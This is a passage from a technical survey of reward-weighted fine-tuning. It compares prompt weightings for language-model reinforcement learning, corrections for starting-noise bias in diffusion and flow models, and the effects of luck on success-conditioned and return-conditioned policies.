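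Studies disagree on whether to skip prompts without a correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues report that skipping them works better, but Heckel and colleagues found that Plateau-R became less stable and less accurate on the puzzles when they set the weight of such prompts to zero. On GSM8K, however, these prompts dominated the gradient early on, and Heckel and colleagues left them out for the first 50 or 100 updates.

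Heckel and colleagues also calculated which weighting brings a single prompt to a pass rate of 100% fastest, given a fixed total weight over the range of pass rates. If time is measured in updates, GRPO's weighting is the fastest. According to their formulas, GRPO takes 6.2 units of time from a starting pass rate of 10%, and Sqrt-R takes 6.9. If each update instead counts as 1/p units, to account for the samples needed to find a correct answer at pass rate p, Sqrt-R is the fastest. It takes 24 units from a starting pass rate of 3%, and GRPO takes 32. This model treats each prompt separately, so it omits how extra weight on one prompt affects the others.

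One of their comparisons shows that the objective alone does not determine the outcome. Averaging ∇log π over the correct answers, with no weight on wrong answers, has the same expected update as Linear-R when the samples are fresh. Yet it did significantly worse on the puzzles than all the other methods, including RLOO, probably because its updates are noisier without subtracting the average gradient of all answers.

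### Between raw rewards and log p

A trainer can also choose a compromise by weighting prompts by p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives raw rewards and γ = 1 gives log p. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, obtain these weights from the Tsallis logarithm, a generalisation of the ordinary logarithm. (They call the exponent q.) The objective is

h(p) = (p^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

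which approaches log p as γ approaches 1.

The exponent γ has a very large effect when success is rare. If the gradient of log p keeps a constant size, the pass rate p on a single prompt grows at a speed proportional to p^(2−γ). A pass rate of one in a billion then takes about a billion units of time to reach 50% with γ = 0, 63,000 with γ = 0.5, 700 with γ = 0.75 and 20 with γ = 1.

When the pass rate p is very low, sampling would almost never find a correct answer, so MaxRL and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. Lin and Ie instead let the model write its reasoning and then, for each sample, compute the probability that it would give the reference answer next. The average of these probabilities estimates p even if every sampled answer is wrong. Their algorithm, GARL, divides the raw-reward gradient by this estimate raised to the power γ.

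They trained three models to answer questions about financial reports (FinQA) and questions that require several facts (HotPotQA and MuSiQue). The models received no instructions about the task or the answer format, and in the first batch the smallest model's estimated chance of giving the exact reference answer was at most one in 100 million on every question. The entries are percentages of correct single attempts on FinQA, HotPotQA and MuSiQue, in that order:

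| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, or GARL with γ = 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GARL, γ = 0.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | – | 43.7 / 63.3 / 0 |
| GARL, γ = 0.75 | 30.5 / 53.4 / 27.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 45.2 / 65.5 / 50.6 |
| GARL, γ = 0.85 | – | 45.0 / 64.8 / 58.7 | – |
| GARL, γ = 1 | 21.9 / 48.7 / 21.6 | 38.4 / 61.6 / 57.1 | 33.8 / 60.0 / 51.9 |

Training achieved nothing when γ was below a threshold that varied between models and tasks. In eight of the nine cases, the γ that gave the best single-attempt accuracy was above this threshold but below 1. Dividing by a noisy estimate of a small number introduces a bias that grows with γ and shrinks with more samples, so γ = 1 has a drawback even when the labels are correct.

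These zeros occurred because Lin and Ie deliberately withheld the instructions, which made the task artificially hard. When they gave the smallest model instructions and a more lenient reward, GRPO scored 30.1%, 53.2% and 28.9%, about the same as GARL with γ = 0.75. A trainer who can describe the task may therefore get most of GARL's benefit by raising the starting pass rate. GARL still did better, but only by about two points, when the model answered each question 16 times and the most common answer counted.

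### Wrong labels and unstable updates

A prompt with a wrong reference answer resembles a very hard prompt, because a good model rarely produces that answer. Weights that favour hard prompts also favour mislabelled ones. To measure this effect, Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with answers to other questions. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% with γ = 1, but only from 30.5% to 29.6% with γ = 0.75. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the gap is large, and accuracy with 16 attempts follows the same pattern.

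Strong weights can also make training unstable. When the prompts included instructions, GARL collapsed on HotPotQA and MuSiQue at the default learning rate, but not within two passes over the data at a fifth of that rate.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, extends the same family to γ > 1 and derives unbiased updates for a finite number of samples. Each update is the average gradient of the correct answers, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many there are. With 16 samples, the factors are:

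| γ | 1 correct answer | 15 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.06 |

The variance of the update grows with the square of this factor. A prompt with a single correct answer therefore contributes 72 times as much variance with γ = 2 as with γ = 1, and that one answer may have been a lucky guess. Zheng concludes from this theoretical argument that γ = 1 is a natural boundary but not always the best value, and that trainers should choose γ based on the evaluation metric and the noise.

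### Does the choice of h matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over the identity, h(p) = p. With only one prompt, maximising any increasing h is the same problem. With many prompts and a sufficiently expressive policy, every h has the same optimum, a pass rate of 100% on every prompt. They compare the dispute over GRPO and raw rewards to the choice between two standard classifier losses, neither of which is always better. They say h may still affect the course of training, and expect the best choice to depend on the context.

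They also question whether log p should be called "maximum likelihood" when a prompt has several correct answers. The name fits a mathematical problem with one final answer, because p is the total probability of that answer over all chains of reasoning. In a maze with several valid routes, log p is the log-probability of succeeding by any route, whereas supervised learning from one recorded route would maximise the log-probability of that route. MaxRL's advantage on mazes is therefore an empirical result and does not follow from the usual argument for maximum likelihood.

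The shared optimum also requires labels that a single policy can satisfy. If a question appears many times in the training data, with answer A in 80% of cases and answer B in 20%, no policy can have a 100% pass rate on every copy. Under Lin and Ie's formula for this case, the best policy always answers A if γ = 0, answers A 86% of the time if γ = 0.75, and reproduces the 80/20 split if γ = 1. If B is a labelling error, raw rewards give the best result, however expressive the policy is.

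The case against the identity is that training is limited, and a shared optimum helps little if the model never gets near it. On the number puzzles, GRPO and RLOO stalled six points below the other methods. RLOO optimises exactly the objective that Davis and Recht prefer. On mazes, 32 times as many attempts did not make up for the difference between RLOO and MaxRL. But on MATH and DAPO-math, where the models started at 30% to 40%, the weighting made no notable difference to single-attempt accuracy, as we would expect if it mainly helps training get past a stretch of very low pass rates.

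Zheng's analysis helps explain why the benefit can take time to appear. For a small update of fixed length, the best weight for each prompt is proportional to the slope of the evaluation metric at that prompt's pass rate. For average accuracy, the slope is 1 everywhere, so raw rewards give the largest immediate gain. Extra weight on hard prompts can produce a larger gain only over many updates. MaxRL's slow start and late lead on GSM8K fit this pattern. For pass@16, the slope is 7.4 at a pass rate of 5% and almost zero at 50%, so giving hard prompts more weight can help immediately. This may be why MaxRL's gains on the larger models were clearer for pass@k than for single attempts.

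Lin and Ie point out that developers often already change the objective partway through training, first fine-tuning a model on worked solutions, which maximises a lower bound on log p, and then switching to reinforcement learning on raw rewards. High γ gets the model past very low pass rates, and low γ then limits how much it learns from wrong labels. Lowering γ gradually might combine these advantages in one stage, but Lin and Ie kept γ fixed in each run and left such schedules to future work.

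## Starting noise in diffusion and flow models

A text-to-image model has two contexts, the user's prompt and a sample of random noise that the model draws and gradually turns into an image. Because users see only the finished image, the weights should apply jointly to the noise and the image, which requires marginal sampling. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty usually gives conditional sampling instead.

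### From noise to image

Developers train these models on mixtures of images and noise. In the simplest scheme, noise x and image y give the mixture (1 − t)x + ty, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image). A flow model learns a velocity, the average direction from noise to image at each mixture. To generate an image, it starts from fresh noise and follows the velocity in small steps, so the starting noise completely determines the image. Diffusion models often add new noise at every step and compensate with stronger denoising.

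*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) describes diffusion and flow models with a single equation in which the amount of added noise is a free setting. Changing this setting alters only how strongly the finished image depends on the starting noise, and the distribution of half-finished and finished images stays the same.

### The initial value function bias

Let q(y|x) be the original model's distribution over images for starting noise x, and q(y) its overall distribution. With a temperature of 1, the target is proportional to q(y)exp(r(y)). Suppose the trainer rewards the finished image and penalises the KL divergence between the new and the original path from each starting noise, but still draws the noise from its usual normal distribution. For each x, the optimum is the tilted conditional q(y|x)exp(r(y))/Z(x). Averaging over the noise gives the images the distribution

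q(y) exp(r(y)) × [average of 1/Z(x) over the noise samples that lead to y]

The factor in brackets should be constant, but it is smaller for images that come from starting noise that tends to lead to high rewards. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias, because −log Z(x) is the control-theory value function at the start of the path. Keeping the first token at 50/50 in the two-token example had the same effect.

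The bias grows as the starting noise determines more of the image. Suppose an "image" is a single number with a standard normal distribution, its correlation with the starting noise is ρ, and the reward is 2y. The tilted distribution has a mean of 2, but the fine-tuned model has a mean of 2(1 − ρ²), which is 1.5 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.72 when ρ = 0.8. When ρ = 1, as in a deterministic sampler, Z(x) equals exp(r(y)) and cancels the reward, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

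A stronger reward would compensate for the bias in this example, but not in general. If the starting noise determines whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, no reward can change the ratio of cats to dogs as long as the noise distribution stays fixed.

### Memoryless noise schedules

If the starting noise and the image are independent, Z(x) is the same for every x and the bias disappears. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by adding enough random noise during sampling to erase all memory of the start. For the mixture (1 − t)x + ty, the variance of the added noise per unit of time is

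σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t

This schedule is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the finished image. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, explain that it works because it makes the sampler the exact reverse of a process that gradually adds noise to an image until nothing of the image is left. The noise at the end of that process is independent of the image, so the sampler's starting noise is also independent of the image it produces.

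Some schedules with even more noise are memoryless too, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets the trainer switch to any other schedule after fine-tuning, including a deterministic one, and still sample from the tilted distribution. DDPM, the standard sampler of early diffusion models, follows the memoryless schedule in the limit of small steps, but its popular successor DDIM and most flow models add no noise during sampling.

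The correction needs no extra network. The paper's training algorithm, Adjoint Matching, generates images with the noisy sampler, carries the gradient of the reward backwards along each path through the original model, and trains the change in velocity to match the result. This requires a differentiable reward. Beyler and Bach found the loss numerically unstable until they gave less weight to the start and end of the path, where the noise levels are extreme.

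In a one-dimensional illustration by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, fine-tuning with a constant noise level missed the tilted distribution, while the memoryless schedule reproduced it. For text-to-image models, they report that their method produces more realistic images that match prompts better than those of earlier methods, while preserving diversity. That comparison reflects the new algorithm as well as the schedule. Beyler and Bach tested more directly whether fine-tuning reaches the tilted distribution, by applying Adjoint Matching to a mixture of two normal distributions whose tilted distribution they could calculate. The results followed the theoretical curve except at high rewards, where the balance between the two parts shifted further than predicted.

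*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) derives a version of the loss for any noise schedule and describes the memoryless schedule as sufficient to remove the bias. It mainly proposes a deterministic sampler. Beyler and Bach point out that using this sampler gives up the guarantee about which distribution the fine-tuned model produces.

### Tilting the starting noise

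The other remedy is to draw promising noise more often. In *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train the model to draw noise x with probability proportional to p(x)Z(x). This cancels the 1/Z(x) in the tilted conditional, so the images follow the tilted distribution exactly. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this theory rigorously and extends it to penalties other than the KL divergence.

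The trainer first generates images with the original model and fits a network to predict how promising each starting noise is. A second random process then learns to produce the tilted noise, and finally the trainer fine-tunes the original model to start from that noise. A normal distribution with a learned mean would be simpler, but it can't represent promising noise that lies in several separate regions. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that the method only moves the problem from tilting the images to tilting the noise, and needs an auxiliary model to do so.

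The first stage can also bring back some of the bias. Averages of exp(r/β) are numerically unstable at low temperatures, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the mean reward instead. As in advantage-weighted regression, this leaves a factor of exp(σ²/2β²) for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. With β = 0.005, one of the temperatures they use, the factor would be about 3,000 for noise samples whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02, and 1 for those whose rewards do not vary.

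They tested the method on proteins, short DNA sequences and images. The DNA task rewarded binding to a human protein. Models trained on a learned estimate of binding, and Uehara and colleagues could check the results against the true values:

| Method | Estimated binding | True binding |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Guidance during sampling, no fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.76 |
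| PPO with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| KL penalty and tilted noise | 0.989 | 0.88 |

On the protein task, their method reached a reward of 0.98 with a KL divergence of 32, compared with 0.96 and 95 for PPO. On the DNA task, both methods with a KL penalty achieved higher true binding than training on the reward alone, although their estimated binding was still well above the true value. These results do not isolate the effect of the tilted noise, because the version without a penalty also left the noise untilted and PPO uses a different training algorithm.

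### Time-weighted control costs

Even an exact tilt can have unwanted effects. In Beyler and Bach's mixture, two equally common parts lie on a horizontal axis, and the reward favours points close to that axis. The part with variance 0.25 has more points near the axis than the part with variance 0.5, so its average weight is higher, and tilting moves probability towards it however far apart the parts are. When the reward is multiplied by 10, the split changes from 50/50 to about 57/43.

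They therefore keep the memoryless schedule but penalize changes to the path more heavily early on, when an image model settles the coarse features, and less heavily later, when it fills in details. The only change to the training loss is that the reward gradient is divided by a weight w(t), which requires no extra computation. Beyler and Bach prove that the new objective amounts to a separate KL penalty on each initial stretch of the path.

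One of the schedules sets w(t) to 100,000 before a chosen time and to 1 afterwards. As the early value goes to infinity, half-finished images at that time keep their original distribution, and training tilts only what follows. The method then deliberately samples conditionally, with the half-finished image as the context. In the mixture experiment, switching at t = 0.5 or later raised the reward without changing the balance between the two parts. At t = 0.25, the two parts had not yet separated, and the result was close to ordinary Adjoint Matching.

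In a second experiment, Beyler and Bach rewarded brightness in a model of handwritten digits. Adjoint Matching reached an average brightness of 0.176, but 18.0% of its digits were 0s and only 3.4% were 1s. The weighted version reached 0.180, with 10.5% 0s and 9.1% 1s. A 1 has so few bright pixels that even a bright 1 scores below a dark 8, so brightness is a poor way to compare different digits. A reward model's scores for different prompts may not be comparable either. If users did prefer some digits, however, keeping the original mix would lower the reward. Both experiments used small models without prompts, and Beyler and Bach leave large image models to future work.

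### Reward-weighted flow matching

Reward weighting can avoid the starting-noise problem without controlling the path. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, generate finished images, mix them with noise as in ordinary training, and multiply each image's squared velocity error by its weight w(y). They prove that an exact fit produces images with distribution q(y)w(y)/Z̄. Z̄ is a single constant because they mix each image with noise that is independent of the noise that produced it.

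Weighting still changes how much each partly noised image counts in training. This is harmless because the fine-tuned model will pass through these images in the new proportions, just as a language model does with the prefixes of an answer. The method also needs no gradient of the reward, so it works with non-differentiable rewards such as an image's compressed file size.

The trainer still has to normalise the weights within each prompt, for instance with a per-prompt softmax. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that subtracts from each reward the expected reward given the prompt and the half-noised image. Without clipping, this leaves the ideal velocity unchanged, because it multiplies all weights with the same prompt and half-noised image by the same factor. It also removes much of the difference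 between prompts.

### Collapse under repeated weighting

If the trainer keeps drawing new images from the fine-tuned model, the weights compound. Fan and colleagues show that after N exact rounds, the distribution is proportional to q(y)w(y)^N. With exponential weights exp(τr), this multiplies τ by N. If τ = 1 and two images' rewards differ by 0.1, their relative weight changes by a factor of 1.1 after one round and 22,000 after 100 rounds. If a single image has the highest reward, the model eventually produces only that image.

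A KL penalty would prevent this, but computing the probability of an image under a deterministic flow model is expensive. Fan and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two flow models with velocities v₁ and v₂, they prove that

W₂² ≤ e^(2L) × ∫₀¹ average of ‖v₁ − v₂‖² dt

where L limits how quickly v₂ can change from one point to a nearby one. They add the squared difference between the new and original velocities to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient α. The bound can be very loose, since the factor in front is already 22,000 for L = 5, so α has to be set by experiment.

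Their first test fine-tuned a model of handwritten digits to produce only even digits. Without the penalty, the model became nearly deterministic. Raising α to 0.8 restored variety with little loss of reward. The theorem may not fully explain the loss of variety, because all clearly written even digits have rewards close to 1, and exact weighting would separate them slowly. Finite samples and fitting errors probably contributed. On small photographs, with compressibility as the reward, larger values of α kept the model closer to the original but lowered the final reward.

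All the online methods compared on Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image flow model, produced nearly identical images when trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty to each method restored variety. The evidence is a set of sample images.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the velocity penalty punishes changes in the sampling process even when the distribution of images stays the same. They keep a velocity penalty for stability but also adjust each image's reward according to how the generated images, as a group, differ from the original model's output, or how similar they are to each other. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this increased diversity by up to 29% at the same reward, compared with velocity penalties alone, and reduced drift from the original model by up to 12%. In one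 comparison, a 9% gain in diversity took 7% more training time.

### Rejection sampling with GRAFT

Filtering gives a KL constraint on the images themselves without computing their probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2026) calls its general version GRAFT. GRAFT generates images, accepts some by a rule that favours high rewards, and fine-tunes the model on the accepted ones. If a(y) is the average probability of accepting image y, the accepted images have a distribution proportional to q(y)a(y). This is the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with log a(y) in place of r(y)/β. This objective does not involve the starting noise, so there is no initial value function bias.

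Accepting each image with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, would reproduce the original reward exactly. But with β = 0.1, an image whose reward is one unit below the maximum would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of acceptance. Anil and colleagues therefore keep the best K of M images, which replaces the reward with a function of the image's rank. Keeping the best of four gives an image at the 90th percentile about six times the weight of a median one.

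They also propose P-GRAFT, which fine-tunes only the early denoising steps. The trainer saves the half-denoised version of every accepted image and trains the model to reach such states. The original model then performs the remaining steps. This tilts the context without changing the output distribution for each context, the reverse of what an early control cost does in Weighted Adjoint Matching. In the two-token example, it would give 69% good endings. Not tilting the later steps loses some reward, but the distribution of noisy images is simpler and easier to learn.

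For text-to-image generation, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and measured how well images matched their prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Steps performed by the fine-tuned model | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.9 |
| First quarter | 69.5 |
| First half | 71.0 |
| First three quarters | 71.9 |
| All (GRAFT) | 70.5 |

DDPO, the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues, scored 65.7. The same automatic score was also the training reward, so part of these gains may come from exploiting its errors. About half of the best improvement came from the first quarter of the steps, which suggests that early states determine much of how well an image will match its prompt.

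For molecules, by contrast, knowing the half-denoised state reduced the variance of the reward (1 for a stable molecule, 0 otherwise) by only 2% compared with knowing just the starting noise. Knowing the state with a quarter of the steps left reduced it by 37%. Consistent with this, tilting the half-denoised states left the share of stable molecules at 90.5%, while tilting the later states raised it to 92.6%. Full GRAFT reached only 90.8%, despite using nine times as many sampling rounds.

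Anil and colleagues also show that a separate model for the starting noise can require little computation. They ran a flow model backwards on real photographs to find the noise that would have produced them, then trained a second model, a quarter of the size, to generate such noise. On celebrity portraits, 100 steps of each model took about an eighth of the computation of 1,000 steps of the original model alone. They also lowered the FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), from 11.9 to 8.9. The method uses no reward, so the result doesn't show how well a similarly small model would learn reward-tilted noise.

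## Random environments and requested rewards

A developer can change how an image model draws its starting noise, but training an agent has no effect on what a search engine returns or whether a robot's foot slips on gravel. When such events affect the reward, high-reward attempts involve more good luck than the trained policy will have when deployed.

### Lucky states

Suppose an agent searches the web once and then answers a question. The search returns a useful page half the time, whatever the query. The agent answers correctly 90% of the time after a useful page and 10% of the time after a useless one. If the trainer keeps only the correct attempts, 90% of them contain a useful page, but the trained agent will still find one in half of its searches. In the two-token text with a filter, which has the same numbers, the model wrote the first token itself, so it could learn to write the better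 one 90% of the time.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) distinguishes the states on the data policy's successful trajectories from the states visited by a policy trained on those trajectories. A trajectory is the full series of states and actions in one attempt. Successful trajectories reflect both good actions and good luck, and a policy that imitates them reproduces only the actions. A state's frequency on successful trajectories is its frequency in all of the data policy's attempts times V(s)/ρ, where V(s) is the success rate from that state and ρ is the overall success rate. This ratio is again the factor Z(x)/Z̄, which is 1.8 for a useful page and 0.2 for a useless one.

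In plain text generation, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so a model that imitates the successful tokens also reproduces the states, and the two distributions coincide. This holds only for one prompt at a time, or when all prompts have the same pass rate, because successful answers otherwise over-represent easy prompts. Russo presents it as true of text generation in general.

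A policy with limited capacity therefore learns less about recovering from useless pages, because they make up 10% of its training examples but 50% of the pages it will get. As with prompts, the trainer should leave the search results out of the loss.

### A gamble and a safe action

Luck can also change which action the policy chooses most often, even if the policy has unlimited capacity. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always gives 5. The data policy chooses each action half the time, so its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.

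| Weight | Probability of gambling | Average reward in the weighted data | Average reward of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (data policy) | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| r | 17% | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| exp(r) | 94% | 9.7 | 1.25 |
| 1 if the reward is 10, otherwise 0 | 100% | 10 | 1 |

With raw rewards, the gamble has an average weight of 1 and the safe action has a weight of 5, so the new policy gambles one time in six. With exponential weights, a win has a weight of about 22,000 and a safe payment has a weight of 148. Wins are rare, but the gamble's average weight is still about 2,200, or 15 times that of the safe action.

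The weighted data don't show this. Their average reward is 9.7 because almost all the remaining weight is on gambles that paid off. The new policy chooses the same actions but wins only 10% of its gambles.

Exponential weights favour the safe action here if the temperature β is above about 2.3, but do harm by favouring the gamble if it is lower. At β = 1, more rounds make the result worse, since each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 15. With raw rewards, each round instead multiplies the odds of the safe action by five.

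### Holding the environment fixed

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where the preference for risk comes from. Let U be the logarithm of the average future weight, with exponential weights and a temperature of 1. For an action a in state s, it is

U(s,a) = r(s,a) + log [ average of exp(U(s′)) over next states s′ ]

An unlikely but excellent outcome can dominate this average. In the example, U is 7.7 for the gamble and 5 for the safe action, even though the gamble's mean reward is 1.

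The tilted distribution over trajectories changes the environment as well as the policy. The agent wins the gamble in 99.96% of the tilted trajectories that contain it. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can partly control the environment. No policy can have that control, so a policy that copies the actions cannot reproduce the rewards that justified them.

Levine's correction is to search only among trajectory distributions in which the starting state and the environment's responses keep their true probabilities. Only the policy can change. The formula then becomes

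U(s,a) = r(s,a) + average of U(s′) over next states s′

The rewards are now averaged over luck before the exponential is applied. In the example, the weights are exp(1) and exp(5), so the policy gambles 1.8% of the time and gets an average reward of 4.93. The objective is average reward plus a bonus for randomness in the policy. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty when the original policy is uniform.

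Fixing the starting state also keeps users' prompts at their original frequencies, as in conditional sampling. For an agent that uses tools, the correction tilts only the probabilities of what the policy writes, not those of the prompts or the tools' responses.

The correction requires the mean result of each action, which a single recorded attempt doesn't provide, so the trainer needs repeated attempts or a learned model.

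### Success conditioning as policy improvement

Rewards of 0 and 1 don't have this problem. An action's average weight over the environment's randomness is its success rate, which is what the trainer wants to raise. Russo calls training on only successful trajectories "success conditioning". The exact fit, π₊, multiplies the data policy's probability π₀(a|s) by Q(s,a)/V(s), where Q(s,a) is the success rate after action a. This has the same form as the update of Štrupl and colleagues. Russo proves that π₊ succeeds at least as often as π₀ from every state, including in random environments. Štrupl and colleagues had already proved the same for raw positive rewards, and Russo's main addition is a measure of the size of the improvement.

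The proof first considers switching to π₊ for a single step. As with a single prompt, the gain is the variance of Q(s,a) under π₀ divided by V(s), so it is never negative. If switching for one step does no harm in any state, neither does switching for two steps, and so on for the whole trajectory.

Dividing the gain by V(s) gives the relative improvement from switching policies for one step, Var(Q)/V², which Russo calls the "action-influence". It equals the χ² divergence between the two policies in that state, a measure of how much the policy changes, defined as the variance, under the old policy, of the ratio of new to old probabilities.

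The gamble fits this framework if the trainer divides each payment by 10 and uses the result as the probability of labelling the attempt a success. Gambles then succeed 10% of the time and safe actions 50%. The variance of Q is 0.04 and V is 0.3, so the action-influence is 0.44. The success rate rises by 44%, from 0.30 to 0.43, just as raw-reward weights raised the average payment from 3 to 4.3.

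Success conditioning can still be very slow. When applied exactly, it can fail only by hardly changing the policy. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the data policy chooses each half the time. After training on the successes, the policy chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The success rate rises by 1% of the possible gain, from 50% to 50.005%.

Russo also shows that success conditioning solves a trust-region problem, the kind that PPO is designed to approximate. Success conditioning maximises the improvement in the states the data policy visits, subject to a limit on the average χ² divergence. The data determine the limit, so the trainer doesn't have to choose one. The χ² divergence heavily penalises raising the probability of rare actions. With a limit of 1, an action that the data policy takes once in 10,000 times can reach a probability of about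 1%, compared with about 16% under the same limit on KL(π‖π₀).

Because the policy's improvement equals how far it moves, Russo suggests estimating the gain from the difference between the two policies on successful trajectories, which requires no new attempts. But the equality holds only for an exact fit, and a model that has memorised a few successful trajectories will also have moved a long way. Russo leaves tests in realistic training to future work.

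### Errors in states that are rare in the data

A real fit is never exact. Let Δ be the amount by which the trained policy's loss per successful trajectory exceeds the lowest possible loss. Russo proves that its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most

√(MΔ/2)

M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often π₊ visits a state to how often that state appears on successful trajectories. (The main text prints this ratio upside down, but the proof uses it in this form.)

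In the search example, π₊ gets a useless page 50% of the time, compared with 10% on successful trajectories, so M = 5. With Δ = 0.02, the bound is 22 percentage points; it would be 10 if M were 1. Two equally common prompts with pass rates of 90% and 10% also give M = 5, even in plain text generation.

M can grow quickly when luck matters repeatedly. If an agent makes five such searches, and its success rate is the product of five factors, one per search and each either 0.9 or 0.1, then M is 5⁵, or 3,125. The bound is then useless unless the fit is almost perfect. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller, but the training loss contains very little information about what the agent does after five bad results.

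### Return thresholds

Trainers often turn graded rewards into successes and failures by setting a threshold. In the gamble example, with any threshold between 0 and 5, all safe actions and winning gambles count as successes. The new policy then gambles 9% of the time and earns 4.64, compared with 4.33 from raw-reward weights. With a threshold between 5 and 10, only winning gambles count as successes, so the new policy always gambles and earns 1. Keeping the best 5% of attempts would have the same effect, because 5% of attempts are winning gambles.

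Russo gives a formula for this trade-off. Compared with labels whose success probability is proportional to the reward, a threshold multiplies the one-step improvement by

√(action-influence with the threshold / original action-influence) × correlation

The correlation between an action's chance of passing the threshold and its mean reward is 1 for the low threshold and −1 for the high one. The other factor, which reflects how much the policy changes, is 1.23 for the low threshold and 1.5 for the high one. The high threshold therefore changes the policy more, but toward actions with lower mean reward.

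Russo simulated 100 actions with random rewards between 0 and 1. One action had a mean reward of 0.9 and little variation. The others had means of 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds worked much better than the proportional labels, because the best action passed reliably and the others often failed. Very high thresholds favoured the volatile actions, and performance fell below that of the data policy.

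### Requesting a return

A trainer can also keep all attempts and give the policy the return it should achieve as an extra input. Decision Transformers, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, popularised this approach. During training, the input is the return that the attempt earned, and when the policy is later used, someone requests a high return.

The context is now the state paired with the requested return, and the distribution of these pairs can change between training and use. In the gamble example, 45% of the training pairs have a return of 0, 50% have a return of 5, and 5% have a return of 10. For each return, an exactly fitted policy matches the data policy filtered to keep only samples with that return. A request for 10 therefore always produces the gamble and earns 1 on average. A request for 5 always produces the safe action, which is the best policy. A return of 7 never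 occurs in training, so the result of requesting it depends on how the network generalises.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues prove in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) that this method finds the optimal policy, but only under stronger assumptions than dynamic programming needs. (Dynamic programming calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.) One assumption is coverage, which means that the requested return occurs often enough in the data from every starting state. Another is that the environment is nearly deterministic, so an action in a given state almost always has the same result.

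In a fully deterministic environment, an exact policy achieves exactly the requested return if that return occurs in the data and the agent subtracts each reward from its request. The policy chooses only actions that appear in recorded attempts with this return, so the next state and reward are the same as in one of those attempts. After the subtraction, the remaining return also occurs in the data from the new state, and the same reasoning applies at each step until the end.

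In a somewhat random environment, the result depends on how often wrong actions earn the requested return by luck, compared with how often the data policy takes the right action. Suppose the right action always earns the requested return and a wrong action earns it 1% of the time. If the data policy takes the right action 10% of the time, requesting that return produces the wrong action 8% of the time. If the data policy takes the right action only 1% of the time, this rises to about half the time.

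Coverage is also hard to achieve in long tasks. A data policy that makes the right choice half the time at each of 20 steps gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Dynamic programming can combine good steps from different attempts, so it doesn't need a complete example.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) replaces the return with a target that doesn't depend on the environment's randomness. The method groups trajectories so that group membership is independent of that randomness, and uses each group's average return as the target input. In the gamble example, all gambles then have a target of 1 and all safe actions a target of 5, so requesting the highest target in the data gives the safe action. Like Levine's correction, the method averages over luck before comparing actions.

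### Policies for several goals

The requested input can also be a goal, such as a position that a robot should reach. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that label each action with an outcome that occurred later in the same trajectory. The policy learns to take that action when that outcome is requested, so an attempt that misses its goal can still serve as a successful example for another goal.

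They show that an exact fit combines two steps. The first averages the policies for all goals, because the new labels discard the agent's original goal. The second multiplies the probability of each action in this average by how often the action leads to the requested goal. The second step improves on the average policy, but the improvement can be smaller than the loss from averaging.

Suppose action a reaches goal A 60% of the time and goal B 40% of the time, and action b does the reverse. The current policy chooses the better action 90% of the time for either goal, so it succeeds 58% of the time. If both goals are equally common, the average policy chooses each action half the time. After the second step, the policy for goal A chooses a only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 52%. Further rounds don't change it. If a always reached A and b always reached B, one round would produce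 a perfect policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with two goals in which a single round lowers the average reward by about 13%. They also prove that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse, even with unlimited data and capacity. The problem disappears if the trainer cares about only one goal and requests it in every attempt, because there is nothing to average and the method reduces to reward-weighted regression.

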